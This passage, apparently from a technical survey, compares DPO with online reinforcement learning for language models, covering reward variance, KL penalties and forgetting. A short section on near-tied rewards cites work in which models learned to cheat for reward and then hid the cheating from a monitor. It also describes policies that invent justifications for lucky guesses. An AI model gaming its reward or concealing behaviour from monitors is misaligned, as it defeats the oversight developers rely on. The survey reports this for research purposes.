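Both predictions held, a better record than the rival explanations have, but each test changed something besides the difficulty of writing. Twenty-five two-word summaries of one post are probably much alike, and earlier sections showed that preferences provide little training signal when the answers hardly vary. The ROUGE-L reward is hard to learn from one pass over the data, and no policy can gain much from a reward model that has learned little. A more convincing test would change only the difficulty of writing, keeping the variety of the answers and the accuracy of the reward model constant.

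The proposal also implies that the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to settle the right choice at every step, but the gap of 10 to 12 points showed no sign of closing. Swamy and colleagues suggest that there is still far too little data, which may be true but is difficult to refute.

### Judging well without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, that a policy can recognise good answers well without being able to generate them. They therefore dispute one step of this account, that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because the policy must learn to do both. For every correct answer to have an implicit reward at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the policy's total probability of being correct has to grow by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor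 is about 22,000, so a model that starts out correct one time in a billion could rank answers perfectly and still be right only once in 45,000 attempts.

One test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. These routes are hard to find in general but easy to check. After training with the DPO loss, Pythia-1B generated no valid routes, even though it distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks. An explicit reward model was slightly less accurate, at 98.0%.

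Razin and colleagues' explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on particular words. It is computed from the probabilities of individual tokens, so raising the probability of one sentence may not raise the probability of a paraphrase, and may even lower it. An explicit reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which is often similar for paraphrases. In a small experiment, they trained both rewards to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, using four fixed wordings of each. Both were always right on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

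In tests with UltraFeedback and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the explicit reward was usually more accurate than the implicit reward on new answers, paraphrases and translations. The implicit reward did as well or better on mathematics and code, so the explicit reward's advantage did not extend to all unfamiliar data.

These results undermine the claim that DPO's reward is less accurate because it has to learn to generate, but they do less to weaken the broader claim about training. The Hamiltonian model had learned almost all it could about which routes are valid, yet it could not produce them. A policy can therefore have low loss on the comparisons and generate poorly, so something must still turn the ability to judge into the ability to write. Reinforcement learning could not have done this for the Hamiltonian model either, because the model produced no valid routes to reinforce.

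### Why DPO misranks its own training pairs

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO often fails to make the preferred answer in a training pair more likely than the rejected one. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Well-known chat models, including Zephyr-7B-DPO and Llama 2 7B Chat, scored below 60% on most common preference datasets.

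This happens because DPO rewards the policy for improving on the reference model's ranking, not for ranking the answers correctly. Let $c$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the rejected answer is than the preferred one under the reference model. Chen and colleagues proved that the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on it is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At β = 0.1, this bound becomes strict quite quickly as $c$ grows.

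| c | How much more likely the reference model makes the rejected answer | Loss needed for the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equally likely | 0.69 |
| 2 | 7 times | 0.60 |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 0.31 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times | 0.007 |

A factor of 22,000 over a 50-token answer is a difference of only 0.2 nats per token. Preferred answers are also usually longer, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability.

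The exact optimum would often rank such pairs correctly. If 75% of people prefer one answer, the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies that answer's relative probability by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, which is enough to overcome a factor of 22,000. Real training stops well before reaching the optimum. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and at the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order.

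A low ranking accuracy is not necessarily a fault. Late in training, ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling, but the win rate of the model's answers fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the model's general ability to write. Low accuracy is also not specific to DPO, since Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with PPO, scored about the same as the DPO models. The theorem suggests that DPO can learn most easily from pairs of answers sampled from the current policy. Their probabilities are usually fairly similar, so $c$ is small and a modest change in the policy is enough to reverse their order.

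### On-policy data and coverage

That observation supports Tang and colleagues, who tested explanations based on the data, the loss and the size of the model and concluded that training on the policy's own samples has value in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has explained how such samples could help when their labels come from a model fitted to the old data. They add that one could in principle compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling. That is true, but the calculation is infeasible for real text, so training approximates it by sampling. The information argument limits what anyone with unlimited computation could learn from the comparisons. Chen and colleagues' result suggests how a limited optimiser could learn more from one set of pairs than from another.

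Fahim Tajwar and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Swamy and colleagues, argued more specifically that the answers the reward model scores highest may lie outside the range of the comparisons. DPO can only reweight the answers in its pairs, and the effect may not spread to better ones, whereas an online method can sample a better answer and reinforce it directly. This requires the reward model to be right about answers that nobody compared, and the previous section showed how reliable it is on such answers. The argument is compatible with a generation–verification gap, which would explain why the reward model generalises further than the policy.

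*The Importance of Online Data* (2024), by Yuda Song, Swamy and colleagues, examines coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent the answers that the trained policy might give. It proves that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, with data that represents every answer the policy could move towards, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, of the answers near the reference model. The earlier example with the nonsense answer shows why. PPO estimates the KL divergence from the policy's own samples, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy starts to write nonsense, whereas DPO's penalty acts only through the answers in its pairs.

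Song and colleagues turned this into a hybrid method, HyPO. The 2025 survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes it as fitting the policy to the fixed comparisons and using fresh samples only to control the KL divergence. HyPO did better than purely offline methods. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, because adding such a KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap and some methods with no reference model perform well. They also note that their own offline and online runs used the same regulariser. This point is weaker than the others, because the same formula regularises more effectively when the pairs contain the answers that the policy gives.

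Kim and colleagues added the idea that coverage improves as the policy does. A first batch of comparisons moves the policy some way towards its target. The improved policy then samples answers closer to the target, so the next batch is more informative. They proved that, for a simplified policy, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes offline DPO at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $C$ is larger the worse the starting model covers the target. Online DPO needs about

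$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting model. With $C$ = 1,000, $R$ = 4 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is about 3,700 comparisons instead of 100,000.

The theorem does not solve the original puzzle, however, because it assumes fresh labels that reflect people's true preferences in every round. If a fixed reward model supplies the labels, the policy quickly converges on the outputs that model scores highest, even where those scores are wrong. The theorem explains why sampling is an efficient way to reach a reward model's optimum, but not why that optimum should be better than the policy DPO finds. Swamy and colleagues try to explain the second point.

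### When a model is too limited for its task

The equivalence theorem also fails if one of the two networks cannot represent the function it has to learn. Shi and colleagues worked out whether direct fitting or reinforcement learning performs better in each case, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
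| Policy can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If the policy is too limited, RLHF still finds the best available policy, because it optimises the true reward and can trade one answer off against another. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which may not be the one that produces the best answers. If the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, while DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reward model. When the policy and reward model are limited in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both.

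Small experiments by Shi and colleagues were consistent with this. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and treated an existing reward model for harmlessness as the ground truth. Online DPO did worse than RLHF when they froze half of the policy's layers, but better when they trained only the last part of the reward model.

Shi and colleagues also found that reward models have an advantage when data is scarce. If only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, a suitable estimator can learn it from $n$ comparisons with an error of about $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is about $d/n$, because the token values from the previous formula depend on all the features. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO's error is about 14 times as large. Ordinary reward-model training does not use the estimator in the proof, but the ordinary reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward still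 grew when they reduced the number of real comparisons from 9,000 to 1,000.

Shi and colleagues agree with Swamy and colleagues that the policy has a more complicated target than the reward model. With unlimited data, the generation–verification gap that Swamy and colleagues describe should stop mattering, while a policy that is too limited would stay too limited. The constant 10-to-12-point gap is compatible with either explanation. Both groups cite the same chart from the experiment with GPT-4o labels. Shi and colleagues take it as evidence that online DPO cannot do much for a policy that is too small, while Swamy and colleagues take it as evidence that online training helps regardless of what data the reward model has seen.

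### When offline fitting is good enough

Recent comparisons still favour online training, but by widely varying amounts. *Aletheia* (2026) compared methods for training models to judge whether code is correct. GRPO beat DPO by 23.3 points in a best-of-n test at 1.5 billion parameters but by only 6.7 points at 14 billion. DPO also caught up with a compromise that samples answers in large batches and makes several updates on each batch, and at 14 billion parameters it cost 4.4 times less, including the cost of making its dataset. The online methods received correct labels for every new sample, so their advantage partly reflects extra information. It might well be smaller with a reward model in place of correct labels.

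Online pairs also helped with image generators. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), DPO on the model's own images beat DPO on a fixed public dataset on all five measures, by 3 to 19 points of win rate. But SFT on the model's own images did much worse than SFT on the preferred images in the dataset, because the model's images were lower quality.

The most useful distinction for a developer is therefore whether offline pairs come from the starting policy or from other models. When they came from the starting policy, Swamy and colleagues found no advantage from a single online round starting at the SFT model. Sampling two answers per prompt from that model and having people compare them takes no more labelling than using a public dataset, and may capture much of the benefit of online training. Offline DPO is also a reasonable choice when answers are short, or when the developer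 can afford a large policy but not a good reward model.

Online training is more useful when answers are long and need planning, when the comparisons come from other models, or when a small reward model can distinguish good answers from bad. The single-batch procedure is a sensible intermediate step. It requires about 2.3 million short samples for 93,000 prompts, which takes a lot of computation, but it is much simpler to organise than PPO.

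A small test can help a developer decide whether to add reinforcement learning after offline DPO. The developer trains a reward model on the same comparisons, then has the DPO policy write 25 answers to each of a few hundred new prompts. For each prompt, people compare the reward model's top-ranked answer with the one ranked first by DPO's implicit reward. If they clearly prefer the reward model's choices, the reward model has learned something the policy has not, and an online round will probably help. If they see no difference, a second round with the same labels would add little. Developers who stay with DPO should also track the probability of the preferred answers, not just the margin between preferred and rejected answers, and read samples if that probability keeps falling.

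### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Existing experiments usually change the source of the answers and the source of the labels together. A better design would train one reward model on a fixed set of human comparisons and use it to label two new sets of pairs. One set would come from the current policy and the other from different models whose answers are about as good. The two sets should be the same size and have similar score gaps within pairs. Both training runs should use the same reference model and end at the same KL divergence from it.

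If the benefit comes from learning a simple reward, both sets should beat the original human pairs by about the same amount, because training on either one teaches the policy that reward. If it comes from on-policy data or coverage, training on the policy's own answers should work clearly better. A third run, using the original answers but replacing the human labels with the reward model's, would show how much of the gain comes from more consistent labels alone.

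Researchers need much more data to tell whether the advantage of online training comes from a generation–verification gap or a limited policy. A synthetic judge could label millions of comparisons at little cost, which would show whether the advantage shrinks towards zero or levels off. Repeating the run with a larger policy would help further, since an advantage that remains with unlimited data but disappears with a larger network must come from the network's limits.

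## Changing the model in small steps

PPO and GRPO change the policy through hundreds or thousands of small updates, each based on answers the policy has just generated. Lambert suspected that changing the policy gradually is itself an advantage where the optimisation landscape is complex. Reinforcement learning often changes a model less than supervised training does, but careful supervised training can change it just as little. Reinforcement learning also has flat regions where training makes little progress.

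The simplest landscape has one parameter $z$, with the training objective as its height. Suppose the model gives the better of two answers with probability $p = \sigma(z)$. If the better answer earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, the expected reward is $p$, an S-shaped curve with slope $p(1-p)$. SFT on the better answer maximizes $\log p$ instead, which has slope $1-p$. At $p = 0.001$ the slopes are about 0.001 for reinforcement learning and 0.999 for SFT, so SFT starts on a slope about 1,000 times as steep. SFT needs someone to supply the better answer, but when someone can, it has the easier landscape, and any advantage of reinforcement learning has to come from the path it takes or where it ends up.

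### One policy-gradient update

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them 3.2, 2.9, 2.5 and 1.4. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, here the average score of 2.5, which leaves advantages of 0.7, 0.4, 0 and −1.1. It then adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

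Subtracting a fixed baseline $b$ does not change the average update, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a baseline makes each update much less noisy. If every score were 100 points higher and there were no baseline, the algorithm would push up the probability of all four answers almost equally, including the worst. These pushes would cancel over a very large number of samples, but not over four. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the baseline. GRPO uses the group's average score, and RLOO, a similar algorithm, uses the average score of the other answers in the group.

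The algorithm often takes several gradient steps on one batch, so the policy $\pi_\theta$ soon differs from the version $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote the answers. PPO reweights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and limits the benefit of changing that ratio. For a token with advantage $A$, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

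With ε = 0.2, a token from a good answer that starts at probability 0.5 stops contributing to the update once it reaches 0.6, and a token from a bad answer stops once it falls to 0.4. If a token from a bad answer has become more likely, the minimum keeps the full penalty, so the algorithm can still correct the mistake. Updates to other tokens can push a token past its bound, because all tokens share the same parameters. Clipping restricts rare tokens more in absolute terms. A token that starts at 0.01 stops contributing at 0.012, and it needs 22 batches of such increases to pass 0.5.

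The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move over many batches because it compares the policy with the fixed reference model, whereas clipping compares it only with a very recent version of itself. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate for GRPO. For each sampled token, the estimate is $u - \log u - 1$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. This is zero if the token's probability is the same as under the reference model and 0.19 if it has doubled, and its average over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence.

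### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

If the scores of the two answers can differ by any amount, the slope is $p(1-p)$ times the gap between them. At $p = 0.5$, a reward model that scores the better answer 0.01 higher gives a slope of 0.0025, and one that scores it 1 point higher gives a slope of 0.25. Both rank the answers correctly, so they are equally accurate, but the policy initially learns 100 times faster from the second.

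Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended this observation to language models. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the answers that the current policy gives to a prompt. In the example it is 0.000025 for the first reward model and 0.25 for the second. They proved that, with very small training steps, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

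$$V^{-1/3},$$

where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing $V$ by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. A small initial slope would not be enough to prove it, because the slope could grow quickly, but Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too. The bound can be generous. In the two-answer example it implies a 22-fold slowdown, while without a KL penalty the actual slowdown is 100-fold.

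They also proved that, for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model only has to give a high score to one good answer that the policy already produces fairly often, and low scores to everything else. Because reward variance depends on the policy's answers, a reward model that improves one policy quickly may improve another slowly.

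To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs of answers labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many pairs came from the policy's own answers and how many from UltraFeedback. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that ranked answers the same way but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all seven rewards on the same scale and used each to train Pythia-2.8B with RLOO. The table gives five of the seven rewards.

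| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Across the five trained rewards and the compressed one, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The compressed reward did much worse than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training,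 policies trained on learned rewards levelled off sooner and could get worse through over-optimisation.

These correlations rest on only six rewards. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five trained rewards in the same order, so only the compressed reward separates the two explanations. The experiment is stronger evidence that accuracy is not enough than it is of how much variance matters among ordinary reward models. It also gives another reason to compare answers from the developer's own policy, since doing so raised both variance and accuracy.

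In a second experiment with four public reward models and several starting policies, the best reward model depended on the policy. High variance alone did not help. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and there was no corresponding rise in the true reward.

Best-of-n sampling does not have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A reward model can therefore work well in best-of-n and still train a policy slowly. This is one possible reason why a policy does not learn to write good answers even though the reward model selects them.

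### Does normalising the reward solve this?

If a reward model has shrunk every gap between scores by the same factor, multiplying its scores by a constant restores them. But Razin and colleagues had already put their rewards on a common scale, and large differences in variance remained. A reward model may use most of its range to separate sensible answers from gibberish that the policy never writes, and barely distinguish the sensible answers from each other. A multiplier large enough to widen those small gaps would also widen all the others.

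GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. In the two-answer example, a group with four copies of each answer then has advantages of +1 and −1, whether the answers' scores differ by 0.01 or by 1. This removes the slow start but also amplifies any noise in the scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also changes the weight of each prompt. With a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 if the policy succeeds half the time and 0.14 if it succeeds 2% of the time. The division therefore multiplies the harder prompt's weight relative to the other by 3.6, and a prompt with 98% success gets the same increase. Sabbaghi and colleagues leave out the division to avoid this bias.

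Other remedies are less practical. The natural gradient corrects for flat regions in theory, but for a model with 2.8 billion parameters it requires inverting a matrix with about 8 × 10¹⁸ entries. Razin and colleagues note that rewarding the policy for high entropy often makes no noticeable difference in text generation because there are so many possible answers. They suggest that combining several reward models may help, since the combination is less likely to be flat for a given policy. A developer should still check that differences in score correspond to differences people can see.

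### When a tiny change in reward reverses the best policy

Small gaps between scores cause another problem. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how the best policy changes when the reward changes slightly. The highest achievable reward changes smoothly, but the policy that achieves it can change abruptly if two answers are nearly tied. Suppose one answer reaches the correct result by sound reasoning and another by a lucky guess followed by an invented justification. If the reward checks only the result, both score 1. The direction of a 0.001 error in the reward then determines whether a policy that always invents its justifications is optimal.

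Developers can exploit this sensitivity by adding a small bonus or penalty as a tie-breaker. A slight penalty for length, for example, selects the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. But a correction can move the policy from one undesirable answer to another. Xu cites work in which models rewarded only for correct results learned to cheat, then learned to hide it once the reward penalised cheating that a monitor could see.

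Xu proved that an entropy bonus makes the best policy change smoothly, and the KL penalty has the same effect when there are two answers. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal probability of the first is $\sigma(\text{gap}/\beta)$. When the gap moves from −0.01 to +0.01, this probability rises from 47.5% to 52.5% at β = 0.1, but from 0.005% to 99.995% at β = 0.001. The smoother policy is also less decisive when the gap is real. With β = 0.1 and a true gap of 0.1, it gives the better answer only 73% of the time.

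An abrupt change in the optimum does not necessarily cause an abrupt change during training. When two answers have nearly equal scores, the slope is also close to zero, so a policy trained on the raw scores drifts slowly and may stop long before reaching either extreme. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this protection, because the two advantages are then +1 and −1 however small the gap between the scores, and they swap as soon as the gap changes sign. A developer who normalises this way has a greater need for a KL penalty or a reward that scores near-equal answers as ties.

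Xu's evidence from language models is mainly other researchers' findings, plus some experiments that perturb a mixture of rewards. The theory can explain sudden failures, but a reward that clearly favours the wrong answer, with no tie, would also produce many of them. A direct test would be to change the reward slightly near a measured tie and check whether the trained policy switches.

Sabbaghi and colleagues use the landscape metaphor for the space of policies instead of the space of parameters. They worry that standard RLHF finds policies with high rewards that fall steeply when someone later fine-tunes the model. Their method maximises the worst average reward among all policies within a given KL distance, which amounts to maximising

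$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

With λ = 0.5, a policy that earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise scores 0.75 on this measure, below a policy that always earns 0.85. After later training on code, models trained this way had 22% higher accuracy on a mathematics test than models trained with GRPO. Penalising variance in reward does not contradict Razin and colleagues, because the policy learns from a spread of rewards and the penalty trains it to avoid the low ones.

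### Does reinforcement learning change a model less?

Lambert's conjecture also depends on reinforcement learning making only small changes to a model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO reward was pass or fail, with no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six general tests. Scores on the general tests stayed nearly constant as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

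How much a model forgot closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues first tested this with a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any digit of the correct parity as a right answer, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

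The three-answer example shows why reinforcement learning might end closer to the original model. Suppose B and C are correct and A is wrong. If the policy drops A and keeps B and C in proportion, the probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence from the original model is then 0.69 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. Training on demonstrations that always give C would lead to the same accuracy with a divergence of 1.61 nats.

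Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training finds the closest policy, but their proof treats training as alternating between exact reweighting and exact refitting, which ordinary gradient steps only approximate. When each answer has its own logit, the first update raises B's logit by 0.15 and C's by 0.10 because the policy samples B more often. The ratio of B's probability to C's therefore rises above 3 to 2.

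Their other experiments separate the possible causes. An algorithm that learned only from the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers caused about as much as SFT. Sampling from the current policy therefore mattered more than penalising errors. But SFT on the closest correct distribution for the digit task caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting.

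In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, which they trained on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model still caused substantial forgetting, but sampling new answers at the start of each epoch greatly reduced it.

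SFT and reinforcement learning also have different targets. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simplified model that the optimum for SFT on new data alone excludes the old behaviour, while the target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning still includes it. Mixing old examples into the SFT data changes its target and can preserve the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that such comparisons depend on the target distributions as well as the objectives.

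### The replies

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) mainly objects that earlier studies trained SFT too aggressively. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced SFT's score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on general tests. In the setting where Chen and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting, a gentler SFT run matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. When a model learned chemistry and then tool use, gentler settings in the second stage also preserved what it had learned about chemistry.

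The comparison does not rule out a difference. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question, and Joshi and colleagues used the same questions to choose the settings and report the results. They mainly compared SFT with a form of distillation that trains on the model's own answers. Distillation worked across a wider range of settings than SFT, although it could also cause severe forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, and Chen and colleagues had found that a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting but kept SFT from reaching the same performance, even after ten epochs. Joshi and colleagues also varied the batch size. A smaller batch allows more small updates in the same number of epochs, which may explain the disagreement.

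Their result counts against the claim that learning without forgetting requires on-policy training. It is compatible with the link between KL and forgetting, since smaller steps would normally produce a smaller KL divergence. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that a Qwen2.5-3B model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its general abilities than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. The reinforcement learning model also preserved about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model used for the task, against 52% for SFT. This does not directly refute the result from Shenfeld and colleagues, who measured KL on the new task, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the general tests. Reinforcement learning also began from the SFT model,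 so some of the difference may be recovery from damage done by SFT.

Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and used rewards that a program can check. None of these comparisons shows how much a model forgets when it learns from a reward model trained on human preferences.

### Are the updates sparse?

Another way to measure change is to count the weights that move. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven algorithms and ten models, and reports that reinforcement learning and preference training changed as few as 5% of a model's weights. SFT on a model's own filtered answers also changed few weights, so the cause seemed to be training on answers the model was already likely to give.

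Much of this sparsity may come from rounding. Many training runs store weights in bfloat16, a format with about two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format and got the same performance with no sparsity.

Learning can still be concentrated in a small share of the weights even if all of them move slightly. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how sensitive a model's own answers are to each weight, a quantity called the Fisher information $F_i$. They proved that the average gradient for weight $i$ in reinforcement learning is at most

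$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{V}\,\sqrt{F_i},$$

where $V$ is again the reward variance. The limit for SFT has the same form, but a measure of the mismatch between the demonstrations and the model replaces $V$. If every demonstration gives an answer that the model gives 1% of the time, the factor multiplying $\sqrt{F_i}$ is about 9.9. For reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for others, it is about 0.1. SFT can therefore move the model much faster towards unfamiliar answers, for better or worse.

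Zhang and colleagues trained only the 0.1% of weights in Qwen3-1.7B with the highest initial Fisher information, and the model's score on a mathematics test improved 85% as much as it did with full training. When they trained 5% of the weights, it improved 99% as much. These results show that training a small set of weights is enough to get most of the improvement, but not that ordinary training uses only that set.

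The size of the change in the weights is a poor guide to forgetting, as the digit experiment suggested. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), however, found that SFT changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning in every layer, and proposed that this is why SFT after reinforcement learning erases what the model has learned. It also says the effect might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger updates.

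### When the KL penalty helps and when it blocks

A KL penalty is most useful when the reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar answers, or when a long run might damage the model's general ability to write. It limits improvement when the best answers are rare under the reference model, because a large β keeps them rare no matter how long training continues.

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a large collection of chat prompts, using PPO and a reward model. With a fixed KL penalty, the reward and the KL divergence both levelled off early. Without the penalty, the reward rose at first, then collapsed as the KL divergence rose sharply. They proposed having the reference model correct each answer as lightly as possible and training the policy towards the corrected version if it scored higher.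 With this method, the reward kept rising throughout the run.

The collapse is good evidence that some restraint was necessary. The continued rise is weaker evidence that the fixed penalty had prevented real improvement, because on chat prompts Ma and colleagues measured success with the same reward model that trained the policy. Over-optimisation would also make the learned reward climb as the policy moved away. Their results on code are more convincing because they come from separate tests, on which the new method beat DAPO, a method related to GRPO, by an average of 30.8% in relative terms.

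When a program can check the reward reliably, a developer can reasonably start with little or no KL penalty and watch the model's other abilities. With a reward model, it is safer to start with a penalty and lower β only if independent judges still see improvement when the policy reaches its limit. If good answers are too rare for any safe value of β, it will probably work better to add demonstrations of them and use the resulting SFT model as the new reference.

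Developers who take a KL limit from another study should check whether it is measured per token or per answer. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token when they fine-tuned safety-trained models on school mathematics. Many studies of over-optimisation instead report KL for the whole answer. On that scale, 0.3 nats per token is about 60 nats for a 200-token answer.

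### How far Lambert's conjecture holds

Reinforcement learning often moves a model less than SFT does for the same gain, which is the best-supported part of Lambert's idea. There is much less evidence that it succeeds because it moves the model slowly. The most informative test is the SFT run on answers from a model that Shenfeld and colleagues had already trained with reinforcement learning. The SFT run skipped the gradual reinforcement learning process but achieved the same balance of accuracy and forgetting. This suggests that reinforcement learning was useful for finding good answers close to what the model already did, and that supervised training could use those answers once they existed.

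The test covered a small model and a reward that a program could check. A stronger test would save the policy at several points during an RLHF run and then train three copies of the starting model by SFT. One copy would learn from the saved policies' answers in order, another from the same answers in random order, and the third from the final policy's answers alone. If the landscape requires a gradual path, people should clearly prefer the first copy's answers to the others' at the same KL divergence. Repeating the experiment on short factual answers and on long pieces of writing would show whether the advantage grows with task complexity, as Lambert's conjecture implies.

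### What to monitor during a run

The developer should record the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy as well as the total from the reference model, because steps of the same size can add up to very different totals. If each of 400 updates moves the policy by 0.0001 nats, the total is about 0.04 nats if their directions are random, but 16 nats if they all point the same way. If the KL per step jumps suddenly, the developer should lower the learning rate and return to the last good checkpoint. The share of clipped tokens usually gives an earlier warning, because it rises when updates repeatedly reach PPO's limit.

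Reward spread is most informative when measured for each prompt before any normalisation. If it is close to zero at the start, the developer should read a few groups of answers. The likely cause is the reward model if the answers differ in quality but receive nearly equal scores, and the starting policy or the prompts if the answers are all alike. The developer can roughly estimate the noise by scoring light paraphrases of the same answer. If paraphrases differ in score as much as separate answers do, dividing rewards by their standard deviation will mostly amplify noise.

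Entropy normally falls as the policy puts more probability on better answers. In the three-answer example, it falls from 1.03 nats to 0.60 at the optimum for β = 0.5. An early, steep fall while the reward is still low means the policy has stopped sampling alternatives, and a higher β or an earlier checkpoint may help. If entropy and KL both rise suddenly, the policy may have started to write incoherent text. Reading a few samples can confirm this.

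## Ordering the stages and rounds of training

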